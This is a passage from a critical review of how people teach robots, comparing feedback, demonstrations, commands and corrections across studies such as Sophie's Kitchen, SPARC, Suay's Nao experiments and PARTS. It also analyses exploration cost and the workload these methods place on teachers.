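Behavior Networks did best at waiting, but only because a robot that has learned nothing stays still. Waiting is correct in 77.1% of positions, so a robot that never moves scores 77.1%. No participant managed to teach sweeping with Behavior Networks. The robot treated a bug's appearance in the pick-up zone as a step in the task, so bugs that wandered into the zone during a demonstration added steps to its plan. One participant's robot had to detect a bug there four times before it would pick one up. An expert who understood the problem placed the bugs by hand and needed only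 two demonstrations.

Behavior Networks gives the teacher complete control of the robot's arms during a demonstration, but it did worse than feedback on both bug-catching actions. This control is of limited use when the teacher cannot tell what the robot is learning from the demonstration.

### Why the feedback scores were so low

The scoring favoured methods that can apply what the robot learns at one position to many others. Confidence-Based Autonomy can do this because it groups the teacher's examples into regions. The camera image contained 76,800 possible positions, but a few well-placed examples could determine the robot's choice throughout a region. With Interactive Reinforcement Learning, the robot kept separate values for each square of a 10-by-10 grid, so it could not apply praise received in one square to the next.

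Suay, Toris and Chernova chose this coarse grid to help the method, because with 76,800 separate positions the robot would hardly ever have met the same one twice. Picking up took about 9 seconds, sweeping 5 and waiting 1, so a robot that chose them equally often could carry out at most 120 actions in ten minutes. That was still very few for a table with 300 entries, one for each action in each square. In Suay's example of successful teaching, only about 20% of the squares had a clear favourite among the three actions. In the other squares the robot would choose at random and be right a third of the time, but the scoring appears to count all of these squares as wrong.

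The study therefore compared giving commands, to a robot that generalises, with giving feedback, to a robot that does not. A robot can also generalise from feedback. TAMER, for example, predicts how the teacher would judge actions in new situations, and Suay suggests comparing Interactive Reinforcement Learning with TAMER.

Suay's experience with another task also suggests that ten minutes was short. Suay used rewards and guidance to teach a Nao to sort magnets into two cups, which took an average of 14 minutes with 360 possible states and 31 minutes with 6,480. The bug task had fewer actions, and the researchers could teach it in ten minutes by any of the three methods. But many participants saw no improvement before their time ran out, and some stopped giving rewards or changed their strategy in the hope of a better response.

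Interactive Reinforcement Learning fit people's habits best. Participants generally praised correct actions, punished incorrect ones and used guidance to narrow the robot's choices, as the method requires. Confidence-Based Autonomy requires a correction before the robot begins its next action, and several people responded too late, so the robot linked the right action to the wrong position of the bug. Three people gave too few demonstrations for the robot to make any confident choice. Confidence-Based Autonomy still performed best despite these problems, which counts in its favour, although Chernova had helped to invent it.

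### Did more teaching produce better robots?

Suay also correlated the robots' accuracy with how much teaching each person gave and with how well that person thought the robot had learned. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Method | Correlation of accuracy with amount of teaching | Share of variation this accounts for | Correlation of accuracy with satisfaction |
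|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Reinforcement Learning | 0.35 | 12% | 0.16 |
| Behavior Networks | 0.48 | 23% | −0.35 |
| Confidence-Based Autonomy | 0.64 | 41% | 0.39 |

Suay takes the correlation of 0.35 to mean that the number of rewards accounts for about 35% of the increase in accuracy, and makes the same mistake with the 0.64 for Confidence-Based Autonomy. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, which for 0.35 is only about 12%. With 31 people, a correlation of 0.35 also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence that people who gave more rewards ended up with better robots is therefore weak.

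Suay concludes that participants judged their robots most accurately under Confidence-Based Autonomy, but the difference between correlations of 0.39 and 0.16 could easily be due to chance in a group this small. The negative correlation for Behavior Networks probably reflects the scoring, which gave a motionless robot a high score even though the people watching wanted to see bugs caught.

### Forty people in Sophie's Kitchen

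Senft and colleagues compared SPARC with a version of Interactive Reinforcement Learning that included guidance, gaze and undo. Their 40 participants were students and local residents who rated their familiarity with machine learning at 1.8 out of 5 on average. Half taught three sessions with Interactive Reinforcement Learning and then three with SPARC, and the other half used SPARC first. Each session began with an untrained Sophie. Participants could teach for up to 25 minutes or stop earlier if they thought she was ready. Sophie then tried to bake the cake alone, and her score was the number of key steps she completed, from 0 to 6.

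Senft and colleagues report that in the first session, the median score was 0 with Interactive Reinforcement Learning and 6 with SPARC. Interactive Reinforcement Learning also led to more failures during teaching (a median of 9, compared with 3 for SPARC) and more inputs from the teacher (a median of 248, compared with 141). The difference in inputs is the least certain of these results, because after correction for multiple comparisons it was significant in only two of the six sessions, not including the first.

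Only five participants (12.5%) taught the whole recipe with Interactive Reinforcement Learning. With SPARC, 79 of the 120 sessions ended in success. People soon became good at using SPARC, and in their last session with it, more than half of the participants taught Sophie the whole task without a single failure.

The median teaching times, in minutes, were:

| Session with the method | Interactive RL, used first | Interactive RL, used second | SPARC, used first | SPARC, used second |
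|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16.3 | 9.36 | 8.97 | 3.97 |
| Second | 7.44 | 5.18 | 3.57 | 2.45 |
| Third | 6.17 | 3.01 | 2.49 | 1.53 |

The times for Interactive Reinforcement Learning mostly show how long people tried before giving up, because Sophie's scores stayed low in all three sessions. Senft and colleagues suspect that participants lost motivation after failing the first time. One of the researchers, following the best possible strategy, needed 4.5 minutes to teach the task this way. At least half of the people who used this method second stopped their third session well before 4.5 minutes.

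Participants also filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after each method, with higher scores meaning a heavier load. For the first method they used, the average was 12.9 with Interactive Reinforcement Learning and 8.95 with SPARC. For the second, it was 13.9 and 7.44. The difference was large in both orders. But the score is an average of six ratings, which include frustration and how well the person thinks they performed. Someone whose robot never learns will probably give bad ratings on both, however little work the teaching took.

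The researcher's own runs avoid this problem, because Sophie learned to bake the cake every time. They show what each method can do with an ideal teacher. In five runs with each method, Interactive Reinforcement Learning took 4.5 minutes on average with 3.2 failures, while SPARC took 0.6 minutes (36 seconds) with none. Letting all 28 suggestions pass would have meant 56 seconds of waiting, so the researcher probably commanded most of the steps, which shows how close SPARC can come to a plain demonstration.

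### How the shared algorithm weakened feedback

Senft and colleagues used the same learning algorithm for both methods so that only the way of teaching would differ. They had changed Q-learning so that value does not spread back from later states to earlier ones. SPARC can work without this spreading because every action the teacher chooses or allows is automatically rewarded, but Interactive Reinforcement Learning depends on it much more.

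Suppose a teacher guides Sophie to the right action in a new situation but forgets to praise it. The step costs 0.04, so with the learning rate of 0.3 used earlier, the action's value falls from 0 to −0.012. Untried actions still stand at 0, so next time Sophie will prefer one of those. Ordinary Q-learning can repair this gap. If the teacher praises the following step with +1, that step gets a value of 0.288. When Sophie next takes the forgotten action, again without praise, its value becomes:

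- with ordinary Q-learning: −0.012 + 0.3 × (−0.04 + 0.75 × 0.288 + 0.012) = 0.044
- with the changed algorithm: −0.012 + 0.3 × (−0.04 + 0.75 × 0 + 0.012) = −0.020

When a teacher forgets to praise a correct action, ordinary Q-learning can still raise that action's estimated value through the praise for the next step. The changed algorithm instead lowers the value each time Sophie takes the action without praise.

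The teacher therefore had to praise practically all of the 28 actions. A teacher who remembers to praise each correct action 95% of the time has a 24% chance of praising all 28 in one run through the recipe. At 90%, the chance is 5%. The teacher can fill the gaps in later runs, but only by noticing which actions still lack praise. Senft and colleagues attribute most of the failures to participants not rewarding correct actions consistently, but their algorithm made this ordinary habit far more damaging than it needed to be. They call their results a lower limit on what the robot could achieve, but the change lowered that limit much more for feedback than for SPARC.

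Guidance was also less powerful than SPARC's commands, because it could not send Sophie from one place to another. One 28-action recipe includes ten such moves, and for each one the teacher had to wait until Sophie tried the right direction. A designer could easily remove this difference between the versions that Senft and colleagues tested. In Suay's magnet-sorting task, the teacher could point at areas of the table as well as at parts of the robot, so guidance covered arm movements too.

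A third difference from the original method probably mattered less. Sophie always chose the action with the highest value, because Senft and colleagues reasoned that random exploration would only lead her away from what the teacher had taught. But if someone praises a wrong action, Sophie will keep repeating it until its value drops. Suay, however, found that with the original, more random way of choosing, learning took over 80 minutes even on the smaller version of the magnet task. Learning was much faster when the robot usually took the highest-valued action.

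Senft and colleagues invented SPARC and compared it with a version of Interactive Reinforcement Learning that they had to rebuild from a published description, because the source code was not available. They described their changes openly, and nothing suggests that they meant to weaken the competing method, but they still had the usual advantage of inventors testing their own method.

### Why the original players succeeded

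Almost everyone in the original experiments taught Sophie successfully by feedback. Senft and colleagues say that only one of 13 people failed in the study by Thomaz and Breazeal. The 2006 paper by Thomaz and colleagues gives slightly different figures. Of 18 people, one failed, a software error interrupted four, and 13 finished the whole task. The 35 failures among 40 people in Senft and colleagues' study are surprising by comparison, especially since their participants also had guidance, gaze and undo, while the players in 2006 could only give rewards.

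Senft and colleagues attribute the difference to the original players knowing more about machine learning. Those players rated their experience at an average of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5 in the later study. These averages are equivalent to 45 and 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. People who know how reinforcement learning works are more likely to realise that rewards have to be consistent.

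But the studies differed in other ways too:

- Thomaz and colleagues used standard Q-learning.
- They paid players according to Sophie's final performance, whereas Senft and colleagues paid everyone at the same hourly rate.
- Their players could teach for as long as they thought necessary, without a limit of 25 minutes.

The time limit cannot explain most of the failures, because more than half of Senft and colleagues' participants stopped before reaching it. The change to the algorithm is a more likely explanation. The players in 2006 gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, so they probably left many correct actions unpraised too, but standard Q-learning could learn despite the missing rewards. Differences in knowledge and pay may also have contributed. Repeating the later study with standard Q-learning would show how much of the difference came from the algorithm.

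The poor results with Interactive Reinforcement Learning are therefore good evidence that beginners struggle with this version of it, but much weaker evidence about teaching by feedback in general. SPARC's results do not depend on this comparison. People with little technical knowledge learned to use it within three sessions, and most ended up teaching the whole task in a few minutes.

### Do teachers want control?

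Senft and colleagues asked participants which robot they had preferred working with, and 38 of the 40 chose SPARC. Half of the participants explained their choice in terms of control, using words such as "command" or "what I want", although the question did not mention control. Several said they had been frustrated by having only partial control over the other robot. Many of Suay's participants also liked being able to give direct commands.

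Ten of the 40 participants nevertheless found Interactive Reinforcement Learning more natural. They said that the robot seemed to think for itself, that its confusion was like real learning, or that people learn from their mistakes. At least eight of these ten must still have preferred SPARC, since only two participants did not. Senft and colleagues see this as support for their view that people who teach robots mostly want a job done.

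This preference is hard to separate from success, because most participants had watched one robot learn the task and the other fail. They would probably have preferred the successful robot whatever its method. The 2006 study gives clearer evidence because feedback worked for almost everyone, yet most players also used praise to tell Sophie what to do next. People seem to want to direct a robot by giving it hints even when they can teach it by feedback alone, though this doesn't show that they want to choose its every action.

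SPARC gave participants full control over Sophie, but before ending a teaching session, 37.5% of them let her complete the entire task without any commands, to check that she was ready.

How much control people want may also depend on how capable the robot seems. *Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student* (Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues, 2011) describes a pilot study in which five people typed instructions to a wheeled robot that had to find treasure hidden among blocks. A person in another part of the room secretly controlled the robot. When the robot could not reply, teachers mostly walked it through the task one step at a time, as if they were programming it. When it could answer with a few stock phrases, they asked more questions and tested what it had learned. Their instructions also became more complex when the robot made no mistakes, and simpler when it did.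 Five teachers are too few to establish a pattern, but the study suggests that people may control a robot step by step partly because it seems slow or uncommunicative.

In their written comments, Suay's participants most often asked for the robot to show what it was sensing and what it understood about the task, and for a more natural way to communicate with it, especially speech.

### Is feedback better for fine-tuning?

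Senft and colleagues suggest that teachers should use demonstrations for the basics and feedback for refinement. They cite research by Kaochar's group at the University of Arizona, which let people mix several ways of teaching. In the group's main experiment, 12 people each spent about 30 minutes teaching a simulated drone to find cargo boats, measure their radiation and write a report. They could demonstrate procedures, label examples of boats, or give feedback as one to three happy or frowning faces. Here too, a person secretly played the learner.

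People used feedback least of the three, and mostly towards the end: 7.5% of all feedback came in the first third of the session, 30% in the second and 62.5% in the last. They spread demonstrations almost evenly over the session. Kaochar and colleagues conclude that feedback was most useful for fine-tuning what the learner had already learned in other ways.

The experiment shows when people chose to give feedback, but not when feedback works best. The learner was a person, not an algorithm, and could have understood the task from almost any mixture of lessons. People may also have given more feedback later because there was more behaviour to judge. The number of messages may be small too, since the three percentages correspond to 3, 12 and 25 messages out of 40, or to some multiple of these.

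Senft and colleagues cite the same group's larger study, *Towards Understanding How Humans Teach Robots* (2011). Its 44 participants varied considerably in the types of teaching they used, how they tested the robot and how they organised their lessons. This variety is a reason to offer teachers more than one method, even if most of them would begin with demonstrations.

There is also a practical reason to expect feedback to work better later. After a demonstration, the robot will usually choose correctly, so the teacher only has to react to mistakes instead of waiting for it to find the right action by chance. A proper test would have two groups teach a real learning algorithm using both methods, one starting with feedback and the other with demonstrations.

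## How exploration cost grows with the number of actions

The more actions a robot can choose from, the longer a teacher has to wait for it to find the right one by chance. We can calculate this wait for a simple task with H steps and n possible actions at each step, only one of which is right. We assume that the robot can undo any mistake and that the teacher makes no mistakes.

If the robot gets a single reward at the end and no other information, it has to find one sequence of actions among n^H. If the teacher answers "yes" or "no" after every action, the robot can settle each step before moving on. The right action is equally likely to be the first, the last or any other one it tries, so it needs (n + 1)/2 tries per step on average. If guidance first narrows the choice to k actions, it needs (k + 1)/2, and if the teacher gives a command, it needs one. For a task of six steps:

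| Help from the teacher | Total for H steps | 5 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one reward at the end | n^H possible sequences | 15,625 | 10^18 |
| Yes or no after each action | H(n + 1)/2 tries | 18 | 3,003 |
| Guidance to two actions, then yes or no | H(k + 1)/2 tries, with k = 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Commands | H tries | 6 | 6 |

Feedback takes three times as many tries as commands when there are five actions, and 500 times as many when there are 1,000. At 9.8 seconds per action, the average in a robot experiment described below, the 18 feedback tries for five actions would take about three minutes, and the 3,003 for 1,000 actions would take more than eight hours.

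When there are many actions, guidance keeps its advantage only if the teacher can still narrow the choice to a few. Guidance that always halves the number of actions would leave 500 out of 1,000, and the robot would need about 1,500 tries.

Repairing mistakes also takes time. With five actions, the robot makes 12 mistakes on average, so undoing them brings the total from 18 actions to 30. If every mistake instead sends the robot back to the start, it has to repeat the steps it already knows, and the total is 48.

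### How much one judgement tells the robot

One bit of information is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of n equally likely actions takes log₂ n bits, which is 2.3 bits for five actions and about 10 for 1,000. A teacher's command supplies all of these bits at once.

A yes-or-no judgement provides at most one bit of information, and usually much less. When the robot has 1,000 actions to choose from, its first try is almost certain to be wrong, so it learns very little from a "no". On average, that first judgement provides 0.011 bits, compared with 0.72 bits when there are five actions.

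If the robot could ask yes-or-no questions about groups of actions, such as "Is it one of these 500?", it could find the right action among 1,000 with ten answers. Guidance that narrows 1,000 actions to two has a similar effect, providing about nine bits of information. A rating from one to five stars can provide up to 2.3 bits, but only if the teacher can tell how close a wrong action was to being right.

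### Where real tasks differ from the simple one

Most real tasks allow more than one right action. If m of the n actions are right, the robot needs (n + 1)/(m + 1) tries per step on average. With 1,000 actions, that is about ten tries if 100 are right and about 500 if only one is. The number of tries therefore depends more on the share of actions that are right than on the total number of actions.

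Robots can also apply a lesson to similar situations, which leaves the teacher fewer steps to teach, whether by feedback or by command. Generalising between similar actions helps feedback in particular, because one failed grasp can rule out all the grasps close to it.

Teacher errors do more harm to learning from feedback when there are more actions. Suppose the teacher mistakenly approves 1% of wrong actions. With five actions, the robot has about a 2% chance of receiving a mistaken "yes" before it reaches the right action. The chance rises to about 90% with 1,000 actions. If the teacher instead gives commands and gets 1% of them wrong, the error rate is the same for any number of actions, although picking the right command out of 1,000 may be harder.

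### Whitehead's analysis of search with and without a teacher

Whitehead (1991) calculated how long Q-learning takes to find a goal when only the goal earns a reward and all action values start at zero. The learner therefore moves at random until it first reaches the goal. Whitehead assumed that every action can be reversed and that the proportions of actions leading towards and away from the goal are the same in almost every state. If more actions lead away from the goal than towards it, the average search time grows exponentially with the distance between the goal and the farthest state.

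Even a slight imbalance has a large effect. For a robot that starts ten steps from the goal, and whose every move changes its distance from the goal, this random walk takes the following number of steps on average:

| Share of moves that lead away from the goal | Farthest state is 20 steps from the goal | Farthest state is 40 steps from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 95 | 100 |
| 50% | 310 | 710 |
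| 55% | 2,500 | 146,000 |

Whitehead thought it likely that in many interesting tasks, more moves lead away from the goal than towards it. For example, a robot that assembles an engine by fitting parts together at random will make far more useless moves than useful ones. Adding wrong actions worsens the imbalance. If only one of n actions leads towards the goal and the rest lead away, each extra step of distance multiplies the search time by about n − 1.

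Whitehead then added a critic who sometimes tells the robot whether its last action was the best one. The robot keeps a running average of these judgements, separate from the reward, and uses both when it chooses an action. With the critic, the search time grows at most in proportion to the number of states and the number of actions per state. Occasional judgements are enough, since halving their frequency only doubles the upper limit on search time.

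The number of states still matters because each judgement arrives after the robot has moved on, and the robot may not return to the same state for a long time. If the robot undoes every action the critic rejects, as Sophie did in the undo version of the kitchen game, the number of states no longer matters. In the six-step task above, Whitehead's limit is then 54 actions when the robot has five to choose from and about 12,000 when it has 1,000. These limits are higher than the earlier averages because they allow for the robot repeating rejected actions.

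Whitehead noted that the critic could name the right action instead of saying yes or no, but this would turn the method into ordinary supervised learning. Whitehead preferred reinforcement learning because it would let the robot use help without depending on it. Whitehead also assumed a skilled critic and warned that a poor one would mislead the robot.

The exponential result for robots without a teacher is avoidable. Koenig and Simmons proved in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (1993) that a simple change to the task's representation or starting values makes the search manageable. One such change is to penalise every action, as they explain in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996).

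Sophie's step penalty steers her towards actions she has not yet tried. Even with only two choices at each of 28 steps, there are 268 million possible sequences, but the kitchen has at most about 70,000 state-action pairs, because many sequences pass through the same states. The number of sequences, n^H for n actions over H steps, therefore overstates how much exploration a robot needs if it recognises states it has already visited. But the number of pairs still grows with the number of actions, and trying 70,000 of them on a real robot at ten seconds each would take about eight days.

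### A test of guidance on a real robot

Suay and Chernova (2011), in *Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much guidance reduces exploration on a physical Nao robot, using the earlier magnet-sorting task. The robot had eleven ready-made actions. It could take a picture, or use either hand to pick up, put down, drop, move left or move right. In the version with 360 states, the robot recognised each object as plain or patterned. In the version with 6,480 states, it had to learn the difference from four measurements of the camera image.

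The teacher gave rewards in every session. In half of them, the teacher could also point at part of the table or at one of the robot's shoulders, which narrowed the choice to two or five actions. A session ended when the robot had sorted three objects into each cup without help. Suay later published these averages:

| | 360 states, guidance | 360 states, no guidance | 6,480 states, guidance | 6,480 states, no guidance |
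|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (minutes) | 14 | 18 | 31 | 55 |
| Actions | 82 | 135 | 201 | 367 |
| States visited | 11 | 22 | 43 | 69 |
| Sum of rewards | +17 | −45 | +58 | −75 |

Guidance reduced training time by 22% in the smaller version and 44% in the larger one. (In the text, Suay gives 28% for the smaller version, which does not match the averages.) Suay and Chernova concluded that guidance becomes more useful as the number of states grows. The training times support this, but the reduction in actions rose only from 39% to 45%, and the reduction in states visited fell from 48% to 38%. Each average comes from just three sessions, and Suay, a roboticist with plenty of practice at the task, was the only teacher.

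The simple calculation predicts a larger saving in actions. Narrowing eleven actions to five should halve the average number of tries per step, and narrowing them to two should cut it by three quarters. But the teacher gave guidance for only slightly more than half of the actions. Some of the eleven were also impossible at any given moment, so the robot had fewer wrong actions to try even without guidance.

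Both versions had the same eleven actions. Suay and Chernova expected guidance to help more as the number of actions grows, but they did not test this. Senft and colleagues did not test it either. They found that teaching took less time with commands, but their kitchen always offered two to seven actions.

### When actions are continuous

A joint can move by any amount, so a robot that controls its joints directly has infinitely many actions. Even with only ten settings for each of seven joints, there are ten million combinations. If one in 1,000 of these were good enough, a robot learning from yes-or-no judgements would need about 1,000 tries to find one for a single step.

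Exploring whole movements is harder still. In *Interactive Robot Task Learning* (Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues, 2022), people taught a Pepper robot to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The robot set the positions of five joints 60 times a second, so a five-second movement consisted of 1,500 numbers.

The researchers narrowed the search enough for people to teach the robot by feedback. They described the movement as a set of smooth curves with only 50 adjustable numbers, and they started the robot from a demonstration that failed to get the ball to the cup. Thirty participants then taught it, either by rating each movement from one to five stars or by choosing the better of two movements. The robot learned faster from the comparisons, although participants found the two methods about equally pleasant to use. People can therefore teach continuous movements by feedback, but here an expert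 had already narrowed the search considerably.

### Saying "more" or "less"

Directional corrections, as in Celemin's COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans, narrow the search without requiring an exact command. After the robot acts, the teacher sends +1, −1 or nothing for each dimension of the action. As *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) explains, the method turns this signal into an error:

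error = h × e

Here h is the teacher's signal and e is a fixed size chosen in advance. The robot then adjusts its policy to reduce the error. If e is 5 degrees and the robot makes the full adjustment each time, bending the elbow 20 degrees further takes four corrections. The robot also learns to predict the teacher's corrections and uses the prediction to set the size of its adjustments, which are larger after several corrections in the same direction and smaller when the corrections alternate in direction.

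"More" and "less" are often about equally likely, so each answer can give nearly one bit of information. A robot choosing among 1,000 ordered settings would need at most ten answers if it always tried the middle of the remaining range. Celemin's method moves in steps instead of halving the range, so it may need more. The teacher can also correct several joints at once, so halving would still take at most ten rounds of answers for seven joints, even though they have 1,000^7 possible combinations of settings.

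The teacher's corrections can be imprecise. In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020), a correction is acceptable if it points anywhere in the half of all directions that improves the movement. This share is one half however many joints the robot has.

*Reinforcement learning of motor skills using Policy Search and human corrective advice* (Celemin, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of adding joints to a simulated arm. The arm had to pass its hand through a given point 0.3 seconds after it started moving. Five people corrected it with four keys (left, right, up and down) while it also learned by trial and error. The cost in the table combines the hand's distance from the point with a penalty for abrupt joint movements.

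| Joints | Attempts to cut the cost by 95%, with corrections | Attempts to cut the cost by 95%, without a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | fewer than 50 | about 210 |
| 10 | about 30 | about 330 |
| 50 | about 25 | not reached in 500 (86.9% reduction) |

Adding joints to the arm made learning much slower without a teacher but slightly faster with one. The teachers corrected only the position of the hand, and the computer calculated the joint movements, so the teachers' choice stayed two-dimensional even when the arm had 50 joints. Extra joints also gave the computer more ways to carry out a correction smoothly. With two joints, it sometimes found only a very different arm position, or none at all. After about 280 attempts, the two-joint arm without a teacher overtook the one with corrections.

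The method also worked on a real arm playing the ball-in-a-cup game. Starting from a demonstration, the robot first succeeded after about 60 attempts with trial and error alone, 15 with trial and error plus corrections, and 10 with corrections alone. Without a demonstration, trial and error alone took about 170 attempts, while the two methods with corrections each took only about five more than they had with one. But teachers who used corrections alone stopped improving the movement once the ball went in. When the robot also learned from the reward, it kept improving until about the 70th attempt.

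*From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) criticises methods of this kind for treating the corrected action as the best one. Suppose the robot turns a joint by 10 degrees, the teacher signals "more", and e is 5. The robot then learns to aim for 15 degrees, although the right answer may be 40. The paper proposes treating each correction as a set of desirable actions, so that earlier corrections remain useful as the robot improves. Speed is another limit. Celemin, Maeda and colleagues expect that someone teaching a robot to control a drone would often be unable to give useful advice in time, and the robot would then learn about as slowly as it would alone.

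### Ready-made skills as actions

A designer can also avoid the problem by programming whole skills in advance and letting the robot choose among them. The Nao's actions lasted 9.8 seconds on average. At Pepper's rate of 60 positions a second for five joints, describing a movement of that length would take 2,940 numbers, but the Nao only had to pick one of eleven actions. Skills also reduce the number of steps, which matters more when the reward comes only at the end. Sophie's cake takes 28 actions, whereas a real arm doing the same task would need thousands of motor commands.

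The robot can then learn only what its skills allow. Hindemith and colleagues make this objection to the experiments in Sophie's Kitchen, where nobody could teach Sophie a new movement. If the programmed way of picking up a bowl does not work for a heavy bowl, neither rewards nor commands can fix it. Someone also has to program each skill, and each one adds to the number of choices. A household robot with 1,000 skills would again need the 3,003 tries in the first table, unless it could rule out most of those skills in any given situation.

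### Practising only what fails

Robots that already have a fairly good policy can limit their exploration to the parts of a task that go wrong. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, PARTS (Policy Adaptation with RL on Targeted Subtasks). Like Res-HIL, PARTS adds small learned corrections to a fixed policy, but only during subtasks that often fail.

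A person identifies these subtasks and specifies where each begins, what counts as success and which parts of the robot's commands may change. AI coding agents then write programs that switch the corrections on and off, check for success and, where possible, reset the objects. During practice, nobody takes over or corrects the robot's actions.

The robot gets a reward after each subtask, so it is rewarded much more often. If a task has three subtasks and each succeeds half the time, the whole task succeeds in one run in eight on average, but a robot practising one subtask gets a reward in half its attempts. Each attempt is also shorter, usually 3 to 15 seconds for the difficult subtasks in these experiments, compared with 20 to 120 seconds for the full tasks.

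In one task, a robot arm had to unplug a cable from one router and plug it into another. It could already unplug the cable reliably, so it practised only the insertion. After 29 minutes of practice with PARTS, it completed the whole task in 19 of 20 trials, up from 10. Those 29 minutes would have been enough for about 49 full runs at the original policy's average speed. The best of three other reinforcement learning methods succeeded in 14 trials after the same amount of practice, but the difference could be due to chance.

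In a second task, a robot with two arms had to sort ten LEGO bricks by colour but often failed to grip them because it had learned with larger bricks. Each arm has seven action dimensions, but PARTS let the robot change only one, how far the gripper opens. With ten settings per dimension, this would reduce ten million combinations to ten. After 17 minutes of practice, the share of bricks sorted in time rose from 54% to 82%.

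The same robot had to put two earbuds into their charging case. Su and colleagues report that success on this robot's tasks rose from 32% to 61%. These figures appear to average the LEGO score with the earbud success rate, which would mean earbud success rose from 10% to 40%. The earbuds also needed more human help. The camera could not reliably distinguish an inserted earbud from one resting on the case, so a person had to check the automatic judgements, and also had to take inserted earbuds out between attempts.

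### What the robot never gets to see

Guidance and commands save time by keeping the robot out of states it does not need, but it may end up in one of those states later. In the six-step task with five actions, there are 24 wrong actions along the route. If each leads to a different state, a robot taught by feedback will have visited 12 of these states on average and learned to avoid them, while a robot taught by commands will have visited none. This difference matters only if the robot leaves the route, but a robot with a 1% chance of slipping at each step will leave a 28-step route in about a quarter of its attempts.

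Suay similarly argues that when guidance leaves only one action, the robot no longer explores, so its policy is poorly defined in states it did not meet during training. Suay and Chernova therefore always left at least two actions. Their guided robots still visited only 11 and 43 states, compared with 22 and 69 without guidance. The researchers did not test whether the guided robots did worse when they started from a state they had missed.

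Whitehead found the same difficulty with a robot that learns by watching a skilled one. The learner can stray into states the skilled robot never visits, and Whitehead handles this by restarting the task. Some of those states can also be covered by correcting the robot in the states it reaches by itself, as DAgger does.

A robot that practises a single subtask can also learn corrections that fail in the full task. To save time, Su and colleagues started most attempts at inserting an earbud with the case and gripper in almost the same position, but their positions varied more during the full task. The researchers therefore trained new networks on all the successful attempts and a sample of the failed ones, then let the robot practise further. Without this step, the robot did worse both at inserting the earbuds and at the task as a whole.

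## What overloads the teacher, and what reduces the load

A robot that needs fewer tries does not always need less work from its teacher. Someone who gives only ten commands in an hour may still have to watch the robot the whole time. It helps to separate six kinds of load, because a method can reduce one and increase another.

| Kind of load | How to measure it | What makes it heavy |
|---|---|---|
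| Inputs | Number of judgements, commands or corrections | A robot that needs the same advice repeatedly |
| Control time | Minutes spent steering | Long or frequent takeovers |
| Watching time | Minutes in which the teacher must be ready to act | A robot that cannot wait or call for help |
| Difficulty of each decision | Time per decision, number of errors | Many possible actions, or no clear right one |
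| Time pressure | Time allowed for an answer, share of late answers | A fast robot or a short countdown |
| Frustration | Ratings, people who give up early | A robot that seems not to learn or to ignore advice |

### What NASA-TLX measures and what it misses

The usual questionnaire for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s for work such as flying aircraft. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, the effort it took, their frustration, and how well they think they performed. Good performance gets a low score, so a higher total means a heavier load. In the full version, people also compare the six items in pairs to show which mattered most, and their answers determine how much each item counts. Many researchers skip this step and take a plain average.

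Like the workload scores in Senft and colleagues' study, the ratings for performance and frustration depend partly on whether the robot learns, and the effect can be large. Suppose a teacher rates mental demand, time pressure and effort at 30 out of 100 and physical demand at 10. If the robot learns the task, the teacher might rate performance and frustration at 10 each, for an average of 20. If it fails, the teacher might rate them at 90 and 80 for the same work, which raises the average to 45.

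The questionnaire also has no item for session length. Ten minutes of teaching can get the same score as two hours, and a teacher gives a single overall rating to a long, dull session with three frantic moments. A fair comparison therefore needs the session length and the number of inputs as well as the ratings.

### Why a falling takeover rate does not free the teacher

Researchers who work with robot arms usually report the takeover rate instead of a workload score, but this rate measures only the time the teacher spends in control. Suppose a robot trains for 60 minutes and the takeover rate falls evenly from 50% to zero. The average rate is 25%, so the teacher controls the robot for 15 minutes. But the teacher has to watch for all 60 minutes, because nobody knows in advance when the robot will need help.

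In the last ten minutes of this run, the teacher steers for only 25 seconds. If each takeover lasts two seconds, that is about one every 48 seconds. The teacher has less physical work to do by then, but still has to stay in the room and keep watching.

Takeovers also come late, which makes them harder to learn from. If the teacher needs one second to notice a mistake and move the controller, then at 10 steps a second the mistake is ten steps old by the time of the takeover. Res-HIL penalises only the last three steps before a takeover, so it would miss the mistake and penalise what the robot did while the teacher was reacting. RLIF spreads the blame further back, but still puts most of it on the steps closest to the takeover. The delay between mistake and takeover probably varies a great deal, since people tend to take over when progress has stalled for a while, and this would make it harder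 to correct for than a fixed delay.

### Advising was more accurate than judging

Judging a learner's actions seems easier than telling it what to do, since judging takes one key press and no plan. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. Twenty students with no experience of machine learning helped a simulated car climb out of a valley. The car is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Ten students judged the car's last action as right or wrong, and the other ten told it whether to accelerate left or right next. Both groups heard the solution beforehand and had half a second per step to respond. They could stop when they thought the car had learned or when they were tired of helping.

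Students who gave advice did so on more than twice as many steps as those who gave judgements, and their input was almost twice as accurate. The difference in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence that they were more willing to help is weaker, because the difference in the number of steps meets the usual standard of significance (p = 0.037) but the difference in the share of steps does not (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues count both as significant, using a threshold of 0.1146, which is the p-value of another of their results.

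Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2021), in *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*, put the accuracy of advice at about 95%, based on these human trials. If advice was almost twice as accurate as judgement, only about half of the judgements were right, which is about as accurate as a coin toss.

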